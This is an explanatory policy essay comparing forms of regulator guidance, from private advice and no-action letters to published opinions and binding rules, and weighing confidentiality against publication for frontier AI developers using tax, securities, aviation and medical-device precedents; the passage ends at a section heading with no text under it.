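# Regulator guidance to AI developers on new safety questions: private advice, published opinions and binding rules

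## What forms can a regulator's guidance take?

Regulator guidance is advice, explanation or instruction that a public authority gives companies about what the law requires of them. It ranges from a phone call with one firm to a regulation that covers a whole industry. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, particularly need it because their models keep turning out to have abilities that lawmakers did not anticipate.

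Suppose a frontier developer is testing a new model a few weeks before release. Its engineers have the model attack a copy of a large company's network, fully patched and monitored by a security team, and the model breaks in and takes control. In repeated tests, it succeeds more often than not. No statute or regulation in the developer's country covers what should happen next. The developer could release the model to everyone with filters on hacking requests, offer it only to security teams it has vetted, or hold it back, and it wants to know which of these the authorities will accept. Such a case is plausible, since in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government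 access to frontier models*.

Such a question is hard for both the developer and the regulator, because each has only part of the relevant information and neither has an earlier decision to go by. The developer knows how often the attack works, what it costs to run and how well the filters hold. It does not know whether a hostile state already has the same ability, which weaknesses the government is quietly repairing, or how a prosecutor would read an old computer-crime law. The regulator knows the law and something about the threats, but it depends on the developer for nearly everything about the model.

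In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) attributed part of the difficulty to the technology, because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and developers can miss them. They proposed reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were building. They also acknowledged that there was no settled threshold for "sufficiently dangerous", and that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. A regulator who answers the developer in the hacking case therefore has to decide part of that threshold in the answer.

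### From a conversation to a binding rule

The least formal kind of guidance is a conversation between officials and the developer's engineers. The developer gets a sense of how the officials think and what it might usefully ask for in writing. But nobody signs anything, so if different officials take a different view a month later, the developer has little record of what it was told.

Written individual advice gives a developer a record it can keep. Agencies have many names for such advice, including advisory opinions, opinion letters and letters of interpretation, according to *Individualized Guidance* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its legal weight depends on the agency. A private letter ruling from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, binds the IRS and the taxpayer who paid for it, but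 nobody else can cite it as precedent, as UNM Law Library's *ABA Tax Challenge Research Guide* explains. Other agencies' letters carry much less weight. The scholar whose study ACUS relied on wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Promoting Consistency and Transparency in Individualized Guidance* that the legal effects of individual advice vary and "remain obscure". A developer should therefore check the legal weight of a reassuring letter before acting on it.

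A no-action letter is a narrower promise. The firm describes what it plans to do, and the regulator's staff reply that, on those facts, they would not recommend enforcement. The best-known no-action letters come from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets. The staff tie the relief to the facts in the request, sometimes let other firms in substantially similar circumstances rely on it, and reserve the right to change their minds. The DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, points out that the letter gives the position of the staff who issued it, so commissioners, other divisions and courts can disagree, and that even a small departure from the described facts can void the protection. That makes the protection hard for an AI developer to keep, because a model's behaviour can change with every update.

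These letters are weak because they don't need action by the full commission, but that is also why firms can get them. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, argued that if every letter needed such action, firms would wait a very long time and more likely get no answer.

An individual order can serve as guidance because a firm that receives one often learns more from it about what the government will tolerate than it would from advice. Some lawyers would not call it guidance, since it is a command. Under section 744.22 of the US export regulations, for example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security may inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for particular exports, where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use them. Importers and carmakers can receive the same kind of notice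 under a rule on connected vehicles, *“Is-informed” notices* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes growing use of these "is informed" letters, which are sent privately to the recipient and let BIS act quickly. BIS can also withdraw them quickly. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, received a letter dated May 23, 2025, and its competitor Synopsys received one on May 29. By early July, BIS had rescinded both with immediate effect, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported.

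In a published opinion, the regulator still answers a specific question, but everyone can read the answer. The closest established model is the revenue ruling, in which the IRS applies tax law to a stated set of facts and publishes the result in its official bulletin. Taxpayers may rely on a ruling when their facts are substantially the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reliance on Treasury Department and IRS Tax Guidance* (2023). A guide from the University of San Diego law library adds that these rulings are not law, although the IRS must follow them.

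Regulators can issue general guidance without a question from a particular firm. ACUS distinguishes policy statements, which tell the public how an agency intends to use a discretionary power, from interpretive rules, which explain how it reads the statutes and rules it administers, and notes that many people now use "guidance" for both. The IRS uses the term more broadly and lists regulations, which are binding, first among seven common forms of guidance. The UK government's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024) is guidance in the non-binding sense. Ministers addressed it to regulators, described its principles as voluntary, and left each regulator to decide how to apply them.

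A code of practice is closer to law. Signing is voluntary, but a firm that signs can show that it meets a legal duty by following the code, as with the EU's code for general-purpose AI. A firm that does not sign still has the duty and must show compliance another way.

Binding rules are the heaviest form of guidance, and they are slow to make and to remove. A US agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, invites comments and may then revise the text. In tax, the Congressional Research Service notes, nobody may rely on a proposed rule unless the agency expressly permits it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced AI chips and some AI models. On May 13, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.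 It issued three new guidance documents the same day, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The abandoned requirements were still in the regulations when the law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

The table sets the forms side by side. The entries on speed are tendencies, and a determined agency can beat them.

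| Form | Who is addressed | Whom it binds | Who can read it | Speed of issue and change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | One firm | Nobody | Those present | Days; the next meeting can change it |
| Written individual advice | One firm | Often nobody; for a US tax letter ruling, the agency and the requester | The firm and the regulator; some agencies release it | Moderate; depends on staff time |
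| No-action letter | One firm, sometimes others with similar facts | Not the courts or the commissioners; staff can change position | Everyone, where the agency publishes its letters | Moderate; needs no vote |
| Individual order | One named firm | The firm, under threat of penalties | The firm and the regulator, unless one of them releases it | Very fast, both to issue and to withdraw |
| Published opinion | The asker and anyone with the same facts | Often the regulator alone; not the courts | Everyone | Slower than a letter, since strangers will rely on it |
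| General guidance | All firms in a field, or other regulators | Nobody by itself; the law it explains still binds | Everyone | Fast; an agency can issue it in a day |
| Code of practice | Firms that choose to sign | Signatories, to the extent the law provides | Everyone | Slow; many parties negotiate the text |
| Binding rule | Every firm in scope | Firms and the regulator; courts apply it unless they strike it down | Everyone | Slowest to make and to repeal |

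### Confidential does not mean non-binding

Whether a regulator's guidance is confidential determines who can read it, which is a separate matter from whether someone faces consequences for ignoring it. People often speak of "confidential, non-binding advice" as if the two properties always went together.

A regulator's demand can be binding without being published. On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a report in The Straits Times by Bloomberg journalists who had seen a copy. The government had not published the letter, but it was binding, and Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers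 that night. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

Whether guidance is public is separate from whether it is binding. Anyone can read the British guidance of 2024, but no regulator has to follow it. Under Section 744.22, BIS may impose the same licence requirement by a private notice to one company or by a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The requirement is equally binding either way. Advice to a single firm can also be public, as when the SEC publishes no-action letters, with exceptions, under its own regulation, *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications* in the eCFR.

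When an agency explains how it reads an existing rule, the explanation is non-binding in the sense that it adds no new duty, but a firm that disregards it may well be breaking the rule itself. In 2026, for example, BIS clarified that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in another country. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, described the notice as guidance, but an exporter who ignored it could still have broken the underlying export rules.

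Pressure can also make voluntary guidance work like law. The executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no licensing requirement. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* judged that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because staying out would hurt a developer's reputation and could bring national-security scrutiny.

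### Three kinds of secrecy

"Secret guidance" can mean that the firm's information, the regulator's answer or the standard behind that answer is kept secret. The reasons for secrecy differ in each case, so an argument for keeping one secret may not justify keeping the others secret.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the firm's own information. In the hacking case, the developer would hand over test results, details of its safeguards and perhaps working methods of attack, which rivals or criminals could exploit. The June order promises to protect participating developers' confidential information and intellectual property, but leaves the details for later.

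A regulator could publish its answer to a developer without revealing how the developer's model works. For example, it could say that developers may release a model with a certain ability only to vetted security teams. The SEC and the IRS have long published answers to specific questions. But some answers identify the firm, most obviously when only two or three companies could have asked, so a regulator cannot always publish an answer without revealing information behind it.

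Keeping the standard secret has the widest reach, because it affects even firms that have never spoken to the regulator. A developer that cannot read the standard cannot tell whether its model falls under it. The June order provides for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the review covers. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the review framework built on the order was still unpublished in October 2026, but the large companies had read it, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

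A regulator can publish part of its guidance and keep the rest secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) separates the threshold that triggers a review from the method of testing. She points out that for decades export-control agencies published thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption keys, so that companies could work out their obligations, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The comparison only partly holds for AI, because key length is easy to measure, while whether a model can break into a defended network depends on the tools it has, the number of attempts and the skill of the people running the test. A public threshold for hacking ability would therefore need at least part of the test method published with it.

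### The hacking case under four forms

Suppose the developer asks in private and gets written advice. Officials reply that they do not object to a release to vetted security teams, provided the developer keeps logs and first gives software makers two weeks to fix the flaws the model found. The developer now has a plan and whatever legal protection the letter carries. Its rivals do not learn of the advice, so one that gets the same test result a month later may put the same question to a different official and get a different answer. The public sees a product launched to a few customers but cannot tell who proposed the restriction.

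If the regulator sends an order instead, the developer learns what it must do but may not learn why. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, and in its view other public models could find the same minor flaws. This is only Anthropic's account, and outsiders could not judge the dispute because the government gave no reasons. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, but rival developers had no text to consult to find out whether the government intended to do so. The public knew of the order because Anthropic announced it and a journalist obtained the letter.

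Private advice can put a company's rivals at a disadvantage if the company doesn't share it. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters were unsure for about a year whether they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations abroad. When BIS clarified the point at the end of May 2026, Nvidia said that nothing changed for it, because the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement by letter. Nvidia therefore had an answer during that year that others in its market needed. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported an estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese companies' overseas operations in the meantime, but the figure is uncertain and comes from one unnamed supply-chain source.

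A published opinion would give everyone the answer that a private letter would give only the developer. The regulator would describe the facts in general terms, such as a model that takes over a patched and monitored network in more than half of its attempts, and give its conclusion with reasons. The developer's question would become known, and others might guess who had asked it. Rivals could compare their own test results with the stated facts. It is less clear than in tax how safely they could rely on the opinion, because two models with the same success rate may differ a good deal in how easily users get around their filters. The public could see what limit the regulator had set and object to it, but attackers would learn that the capability exists.

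A binding rule helps the developer that asked less than private advice or a published opinion would. The developer's model is due for release in weeks, and the regulator still has to draft a proposal, collect comments and revise the text. Competitors, security researchers and the public see the proposal when the developer does and can comment on it before it becomes final. By the time the rule is final, the ability that prompted the question may be common, and the threshold may need changing before the rule has applied to anyone. But the rule will also cover developers that found the same ability in their own models and chose not to ask.

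## Do firms disclose more when advice is confidential?

Firms probably ask some questions in confidence that they would not ask otherwise, though nobody has measured how many. Experience in tax and securities suggests that firms also keep asking when a regulator publishes its answers, particularly if it delays publication or removes the firm's name. Firms that stay silent often also worry that a question will draw the regulator's attention to something it might never have noticed.

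### The developer's choice as a sum

Take again the developer whose model can break into a monitored network. If no law obliges it to tell anyone, it will ask the regulator only if asking leaves it better off than deciding alone. A clear answer has a value, since the developer can release the model with less fear that officials will object later. Against that it has to set the cost of exposure (what it loses when others learn what it asked), the added risk of enforcement (officials may act on what it told them) and the cost of delay while it waits. The developer asks if

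value of the answer > exposure + enforcement + delay.

Suppose, for illustration, that the answer is worth 10 to the developer, and that the enforcement risk reduces that value by 3 and the delay by 2. The developer then asks whenever exposure would reduce it by less than the remaining 5.

| Form of advice | Value | Exposure | Enforcement | Delay | Net for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +3 |
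| Published with the firm's name | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Published late, name removed | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | +2 |
| Published with the name, plus a promise not to enforce on the disclosed facts | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A firm that seeks confidential advice still risks exposure, because officials change jobs and documents leak. Someone may also ask for the file under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request federal agency records, subject to listed exemptions.

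Now suppose that nine rivals face the same question and that each would gain 4 points from reading the answer, or 36 in total. The developer prefers confidential advice to late publication without its name by only 1 point, but confidentiality deprives its rivals of all 36. Publishing with the name doesn't help them either, because the developer would net −3 from asking and so would never ask, leaving the regulator with nothing to publish. A regulator that compares only full secrecy with named publication will therefore choose secrecy and overlook late, anonymous publication, which is nearly as good for the developer and far better for its rivals.

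The promise not to enforce raises the developer's net gain in the named case to 0, which leaves it indifferent. If the regulator combines the promise with late, anonymous publication, the developer nets +5, more than it gets from confidential advice without a promise. But the promise also means the public gives up the chance to punish conduct that turns out to be harmful. The figure of 36 is also too high, because some of a rival's gain from reaching the market sooner comes out of the asking firm's sales, and because the sum leaves out any help that a published answer gives to attackers.

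### Why firms report on themselves, and why they often don't

How much enforcement discourages a firm from disclosing depends on the difference between what happens to it if it speaks up and what happens if it keeps quiet. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the economic model in which an authority catches only some of those who cause harm.

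For example, suppose an authority catches one chemical spill in four and fines the factory 100, so a spill costs a factory 25 on average. If the authority also fines factories 100 when they report their own spills, none will report. If it fines them slightly less than 25 instead, reporting becomes the cheaper choice, and factories still have about the same incentive to prevent spills because they expect each one to cost about 25. Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of such a scheme. The authority does not have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

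Neither advantage requires confidentiality. Reporting must leave the firm no worse off than staying silent, and publicity is only one of the things that can make it worse off. The reasoning also doesn't support full immunity for harm already done, because a factory that pays no penalty after reporting a spill has little reason to prevent the next one. A developer that asks for advice before releasing a model has a stronger claim to a promise of immunity, because nobody has been hurt yet. The promise would have to be limited to the facts and conduct the developer described. Otherwise, the developer could mention a risk in a letter and treat the reply as permission for whatever it did next.

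Firms have long been able to ask tax authorities for a ruling in advance, but they seldom do. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, counted 30,869 US tax cases filed in the courts in 2007 and 79,479 appeals inside the IRS, but only 1,436 private letter rulings. He doubted that expense or delay explained the gap. A firm with a doubtful transaction has usually paid for the legal research anyway. A ruling often took three to six months, but IRS officials would, when they could, tell the taxpayer within 21 days which way they were leaning.

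His main explanation is that requesting a ruling draws the IRS's attention. The IRS audited about 1% of individual and corporate returns in 2007, but it examines every transaction on which a taxpayer requests a ruling. Large corporations in some industries already expected an audit every year, but a request would still point the IRS to an issue that its auditors might have missed. A request also sends the question to specialists at the national office, who make fewer mistakes than examiners in the district offices. Taxpayers prefer the examiners who make more mistakes, because they can appeal the mistakes that hurt them and keep quiet about the rest.

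A taxpayer who expects the IRS to refuse a request can withdraw it before anyone signs the ruling, but the national office then tells the officials who examine that taxpayer's return what it had been inclined to decide. Between 2002 and 2006, taxpayers made about 1,652 requests a year, excluding those for routine accounting changes, and withdrew about 320. So roughly one request in five never produced a published answer. Since taxpayers withdraw mainly to avoid a refusal, the published rulings probably make the IRS look more permissive than it was.

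In Givati's account, publicity also matters, but through its effect on the regulator. Letter rulings are public, and lawyers and courts use them as evidence of what the IRS thinks, although they are not formal precedents. A generous answer to one taxpayer may therefore cost revenue from many others, which makes the IRS slower to give it. The firm's 10 points for a clear answer would shrink even if nobody could identify the firm. This caution may be useful in a safety regulator, since officials who know that nine other developers will rely on their answer have good reason to think harder before they approve a release.

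A firm can also gain by acting without asking the regulator first. Givati imagines a deal that earns a taxpayer $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, and there is an 80% chance that a court would pick the higher figure. The taxpayer could instead do another deal that leaves $40,000 after tax. If it asks the IRS first and is told the tax is $80,000, it will choose the other deal, because going to court over the original would leave it only $32,000 on average. If it has already done the original deal, it can no longer switch, and it will go to court, because $32,000 is more than the $20,000 it would keep by paying the higher tax. An IRS that fears losing the case, and with it future revenue, may then accept the lower tax.

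A developer that releases a model before asking for guidance puts officials in a similar position. Its leverage is greatest if it publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let others run the model, because nobody can recall the copies. A company that keeps the model on its own servers has less leverage because it can still withdraw it, as Anthropic did after the order of June 2026.

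Some taxpayers still ask for rulings. When a company splits off part of its business and the split fails to qualify as tax-free, the company and its shareholders both owe tax, and the shareholders may sue the managers. In 2007 the IRS issued 123 rulings on such spin-offs and on transactions by private foundations, where mistakes are also costly. Releasing a frontier model is more like these transactions than like filing an ordinary tax return, because it is rare, expensive and hard to reverse. Developers may therefore value an answer enough to accept a good deal of exposure.

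Some newer evidence suggests that asking for a ruling draws scrutiny. *Private Letter Rulings*, a 2025 conference paper, covers 16,383 firm-years (each is one firm observed for one year) from 2010 to 2023 and reports that the tax authority monitored firms that requested rulings more than other firms. That fits Givati's account, but it is weaker evidence that the requests caused the monitoring, since a firm with complicated tax affairs is likely both to ask more questions and to attract more attention.

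### What happened when US tax rulings became public

Until the mid-1970s the IRS kept its letter rulings secret, but some tax practitioners knew about them. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings* (1975), Martin Ginsburg, who chaired the tax section of the New York State Bar Association, told senators that practitioners at the section's annual meeting had compared important rulings they had obtained privately. The head of the IRS, Donald Alexander, had arrived early for a speech and took notes. He later said he had learned more about his agency's current ruling policy that morning than in the previous six months in Washington.

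Specialists traded rulings with one another, while less specialised advisers and their clients did not get them. Ginsburg called this a problem of "secret law". He did not believe that well-connected taxpayers were getting special treatment, but he thought the public was entitled to check. When a regulator advises a firm confidentially, some rivals may still learn of the answer, and they are likely to be the ones who already deal with the regulator most.

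The secrecy of IRS letter rulings ended in court. In February 1972, Tax Analysts and Advocates asked the IRS to release its letter rulings on the deductions that mining companies take as their deposits run down. The IRS refused, and in 1973 a federal district court ordered it to disclose some of the documents, according to Tax Notes, a tax publication. The IRS appealed and lost again in 1974, in a decision that Tax Notes reproduces as *FOIA Requires Disclosure of Letter Rulings*. The IRS had argued that letter rulings were part of confidential tax returns, but two appeals courts rejected that argument, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Grenier v. US Internal Revenue Service* (1978).

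Congress settled the matter in the Tax Reform Act of 1976 by opening the text of rulings to the public, with exceptions (section 6110 of the tax code, *Public inspection of written determinations*). The IRS explained in its 1978 report that before releasing a ruling, it removed the taxpayer's identity, trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. It generally released rulings requested after October 31, 1976 within 90 days of sending them to the taxpayer. It was also opening about 80,000 older rulings, and the public could read 25,000 of them by the end of 1978.

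Ginsburg had supported publishing IRS rulings but wanted the requests and background files kept closed. He gave the example of a small-company owner who asks for a ruling before selling the company and has to disclose the price. If the sale falls through for a reason unrelated to the ruling and the file is public, competitors and the next buyer know what the owner was willing to accept, but the public learns nothing useful about tax law.

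Ginsburg objected even more strongly to letting outsiders take part. Tax Analysts and Advocates had proposed to collect the new requests every Monday, pick out the significant ones and tell the IRS how to decide them. He thought this would turn each request into "a little town meeting". A taxpayer closing a deal in eight months needs an answer in about three, and would stop asking if it could not count on getting one in time. In the illustrative sum, raising the harm from delay from 2 to 5 changes the total for delayed, anonymous publication from +2 to −1. A regulator that wants public comment on a frontier model's release faces the same problem, and can partly avoid it by inviting comments after it has answered the developer.

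No clean comparison shows whether taxpayers asked for fewer rulings once the rulings became public. *Revenue Rulings and Tax Planning* gives 28,346 ruling requests handled in 1974, and the IRS acted on 25,357 requests for rulings and technical advice in 1978. The second figure is about 11% lower, but the two counts may not cover the same things. Most of the 1978 requests were also routine ones to change an accounting method or period, which are weak evidence of whether publicity deters difficult questions.

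The IRS's *Transitional Quarter Appendix to the 1976 Annual Report* (1976) allows a closer comparison. It covers July to September 1976, the last full quarter before new requests became subject to publication, and breaks requests down by subject, as the 1978 report does. The table shows the quarter's figures multiplied by four for comparison with a full year.

| Requests from taxpayers that the IRS closed | July–September 1976, times four | Fiscal year 1978 |
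|---|---|---|
| Changes of accounting method or period | 17,332 | 17,391 |
| All other requests | 8,860 | 7,314 |

Routine accounting requests hardly changed, while all other requests fell by about 17%. This is roughly what one would expect if publicity deterred taxpayers. The accounting requests serve as a crude control group because, according to Givati, the IRS did not publish its answers to them, at least in the 2000s.

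This is still a poor experiment. One summer quarter may not represent a year, and the IRS counted requests when it finished with them, which could be months after taxpayers sent them. The 1976 Act also changed much else in the tax law. And the IRS had been losing in court since 1973, so anyone who asked in early 1976 already had reason to expect disclosure. That last problem would make the true effect larger than the table suggests, while the others could make it larger or smaller. The figures are compatible with publicity deterring a minority of questions, but hard to reconcile with firms ceasing to ask altogether once answers become public.

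Requests later fell much further, although the rules on publication had not changed. Givati found that the IRS issued 5,782 letter rulings in 1981, five years after Congress made them public, and 1,436 in 2007. The IRS charged no fee until 1987, and by 2007 the standard fee was $10,000. Givati accepted that fees explained part of the fall, though the number of rulings stayed fairly level from 1993 to 2006 while the fee rose. In *How IRS Fee Increases Are Hurting Tax Compliance and Administration*, the National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group that opposes the increases, describes a similar decline between 2010 and 2023, although requests rose for the first few years.

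Practitioners sometimes blame publicity for firms' reluctance to seek rulings. Tax directors have been avoiding them because of new disclosure rules, including EU ones, according to International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’*. But those rules make firms report their tax arrangements and their profits in each country to the authorities, so the added risk of enforcement could deter firms as much as public exposure does.

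### SEC letters carry the name

The SEC discloses more than the IRS, because its no-action letters normally name the firm that asked. The agency has made them public since about 1970. A firm can ask the staff to delay publishing a letter for up to 120 days after they reply. If the staff think the delay is unjustified, they tell the firm, which then has 30 days to withdraw its request for advice and keep it out of the public file.

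Firms have requested no-action letters for more than fifty years, even though publication with the firm's name came to −3 in the illustrative sum. They do so partly because a no-action letter contains the promise that raises that total to 0. Delayed publication also helps, because a company worried about a pending deal can often complete it before anyone reads the letter. If a 120-day delay cut the harm of exposure from 8 to 6, the total would rise to +2. Many financial questions also aren't embarrassing to ask.

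This experience shows that named publication can work, but without a reliable count of requests from before 1970, nobody can say how many firms stopped asking. Firms that still ask either have little to fear from publicity or value the promise highly, and a developer with a dangerous model may not fit either description. It would have to weigh press coverage of its hacking tool against a promise that, as the first section explained, does not bind the commissioners or the courts.

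### In aviation, the collector cannot punish

Aviation directly addresses the risk that disclosure will lead to enforcement. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots through an internal safety programme, but the warning did not reach other airlines because there was no good way to share it.

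The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, first planned to collect such reports itself. Pilots had little reason to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Its analysts read each report, may phone the reporter for details, and then remove the identifying information. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and puts the anonymous account in a searchable public database.

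Under federal aviation regulations, the FAA may not use reports sent to NASA in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it also will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided they sent NASA a report within ten days. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that a violation took place. These limits address the objection to full immunity, because a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose cannot avoid the penalty by filing a report.

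NASA receives roughly 100,000 voluntary reports a year and has received more than two million in all. Confidentiality, the separate collector and the protection from penalties were introduced together, so these figures don't show how much each contributes. A pilot who fears a penalty has a motive to file even without much interest in safety. The total is also a poor measure of how often errors happen, because people choose whether to report.

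NASA's reporting system also does not give advice. A pilot reports an error that has already happened and doesn't need a reply. A developer that wants to know whether it may release a model next month does need one, and an agency without power over developers cannot give an answer that protects them. A neutral body could remove the developer's name and pass the question to the regulator, but the protection would still have to come from the regulator, just as the FAA, not NASA, waives the penalty for pilots.

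### When only a few firms could have asked

Removing names protects identities in tax because thousands of companies do similar deals, and in aviation because many crews fly similar routes. It may do little to hide the identity of a frontier AI developer because there are only a handful of them.

Suppose, in the same calculation, that the regulator publishes late and without the name, but others work out who asked with probability q. The developer's loss from exposure is then 3 if they fail and 8 if they succeed, or 3 + 5q on average. It can bear a loss of at most 5, so it asks only if q is below 0.4. If any of ten firms could have asked, a blind guess is right one time in ten. With three candidates, it is right one time in three, and a single clue can raise q above 0.4. For example, if one of the three has just offered a new model only to vetted security teams, almost everyone will know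 which firm asked.

A promise not to enforce changes this result. With the enforcement cost at 0, the developer nets 5 − 5q, which stays above zero unless identification is certain. In a small industry, protection from enforcement may therefore do more to encourage questions than removing the developer's name. Such protection is also harder to give. A tax ruling at worst costs the firm some tax, but a developer that describes its model's hacking ability gives officials the facts they would need to order the model's withdrawal. A promise from the officials who gave the advice offers little protection if another department can still issue that order.

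Delaying publication suits AI better than keeping the developer anonymous. Much of what a developer wants to hide before a launch, such as its date and what the model can do, becomes public at the launch anyway. A regulator that publishes its answer afterwards therefore reveals less, provided it leaves out working attacks and waits until software makers have fixed the flaws. Some British regulators already publish summaries of advice they gave in private. A set number of days may be the wrong delay, because a launch can slip. Tying publication to the release would protect the developer better.

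Having fewer firms also reduces the total benefit of publication to rivals, from 36 with nine rivals to 8 with two. That is still eight times what the first developer saves by keeping the answer confidential, and it doesn't count smaller companies that will reach the same ability a year later or outside researchers who could point out a mistake in the regulator's reasoning.

The attention that deters taxpayers may be less of an obstacle for frontier developers, at least after a release. Most tax returns are never audited, but security researchers and rival companies start testing a new frontier model within hours, so a developer that says nothing about a hacking ability can expect others to find it. Before a release, or when a company uses a model only internally, a developer that stays silent is much less likely to be found out, and regulators depend most on the developer to speak first.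 Some US states now require developers to report certain incidents, but developers can still choose whether to raise a question about a model that has not yet caused one.

Regulators could also take confidential reports from individuals, as NASA does in aviation. There are only a few frontier developers, but they employ thousands of people who see test results. An engineer's report might still reveal the company to anyone who knows the field, but it need not reveal the engineer. The regulator could then learn of a problem even if the company decided that disclosing it was against its interests, though the engineer would want protection from the employer as well as from the government.

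## How does a private answer become a public rule?

A regulator's private answer usually becomes public when the firm then needs a formal decision. It becomes a rule for others when later firms can use that decision too. If the firm needs only the advice, the advice tends to stay private.

Tax rulings and SEC letters became public when a court, Congress or the agency opened a whole class of documents at once. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft, cars, medicines and consumer credit have handled single questions about new technology in other ways. Some of those questions led to a regulation, and others led only to an answer to one firm.

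### An eye test that created a device class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will discuss a new medical device before its maker submits any application. The maker sends specific questions, such as how to design a trial, in a request called a Pre-Submission. Officials reply in writing and, if asked, also meet with the maker, who drafts the minutes. According to FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025), the agency keeps even the existence of such a request confidential, as far as the Freedom of Information Act and other disclosure laws allow.

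The feedback binds neither side. FDA can raise new questions when the maker submits its application. The maker doesn't have to follow the advice, but if it doesn't, its application should explain why. FDA also will not use the process to review a maker's data in advance.

IDx, a company in Iowa, spent years talking to FDA about IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy. The disease damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the program decides without a doctor whether the patient needs a specialist. Michael Abramoff, who founded the company, wrote with Tobey and Char in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* that no earlier approval could serve as guidance. He said in Digital Diagnostics' *Interview with Dr. Michael Abramoff, President of IDx* that the conversations about how to validate such a program took seven years.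 FDAnews' *Profile* says eight years. A rival working on the same problem could not read what FDA had told IDx.

US medical device law automatically places a new kind of device in class III, the most heavily regulated class, however small the risk. The maker must then go through premarket approval unless it can show that its device is substantially equivalent to a suitable one already on the market, called a predicate. If no predicate exists, the maker can ask FDA for a "De Novo" classification, which puts the new type of device in a lower class. Other makers can then use the first device as their predicate and follow the less burdensome 510(k) process, as FDA explained in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026).

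IDx applied on January 12, 2018, and FDA granted the request 89 days later. According to FDA's summary of the decision, reproduced by Innolitics, IDx enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and gave four hours of training to camera operators with no experience of eye imaging. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the program caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, or 87.4%, against a target of 85%. It correctly cleared 89.5% of the rest, against a target of 82.5%.

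The summary also includes figures that critics can use to challenge FDA's decision. Another 35 patients had no complete expert reading to compare with the program's result. If all of them had been ill, the program's detection rate would have been 80.7%, below the target.

FDA named the new class "retinal diagnostic software device" and attached special controls, which are binding requirements for every device in the class. A maker must, among other things:

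- measure the program's accuracy under the conditions in which clinics will use it;
- train users, and test whether the training works;
- warn that the program screens only for the named disease;
- define in advance how large a technical change could affect safety or effectiveness.

The special controls contain no pass mark. The targets of 85% and 82.5% appear in the summary of IDx's trial, so later makers can learn what to measure from the regulation and roughly how well they need to do from the published case. A regulator of frontier models could divide its guidance the same way. A rule listing the hacking tests that a developer must run would probably go out of date more slowly than one that fixed a score.

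### Rivals used the decision before the regulation appeared

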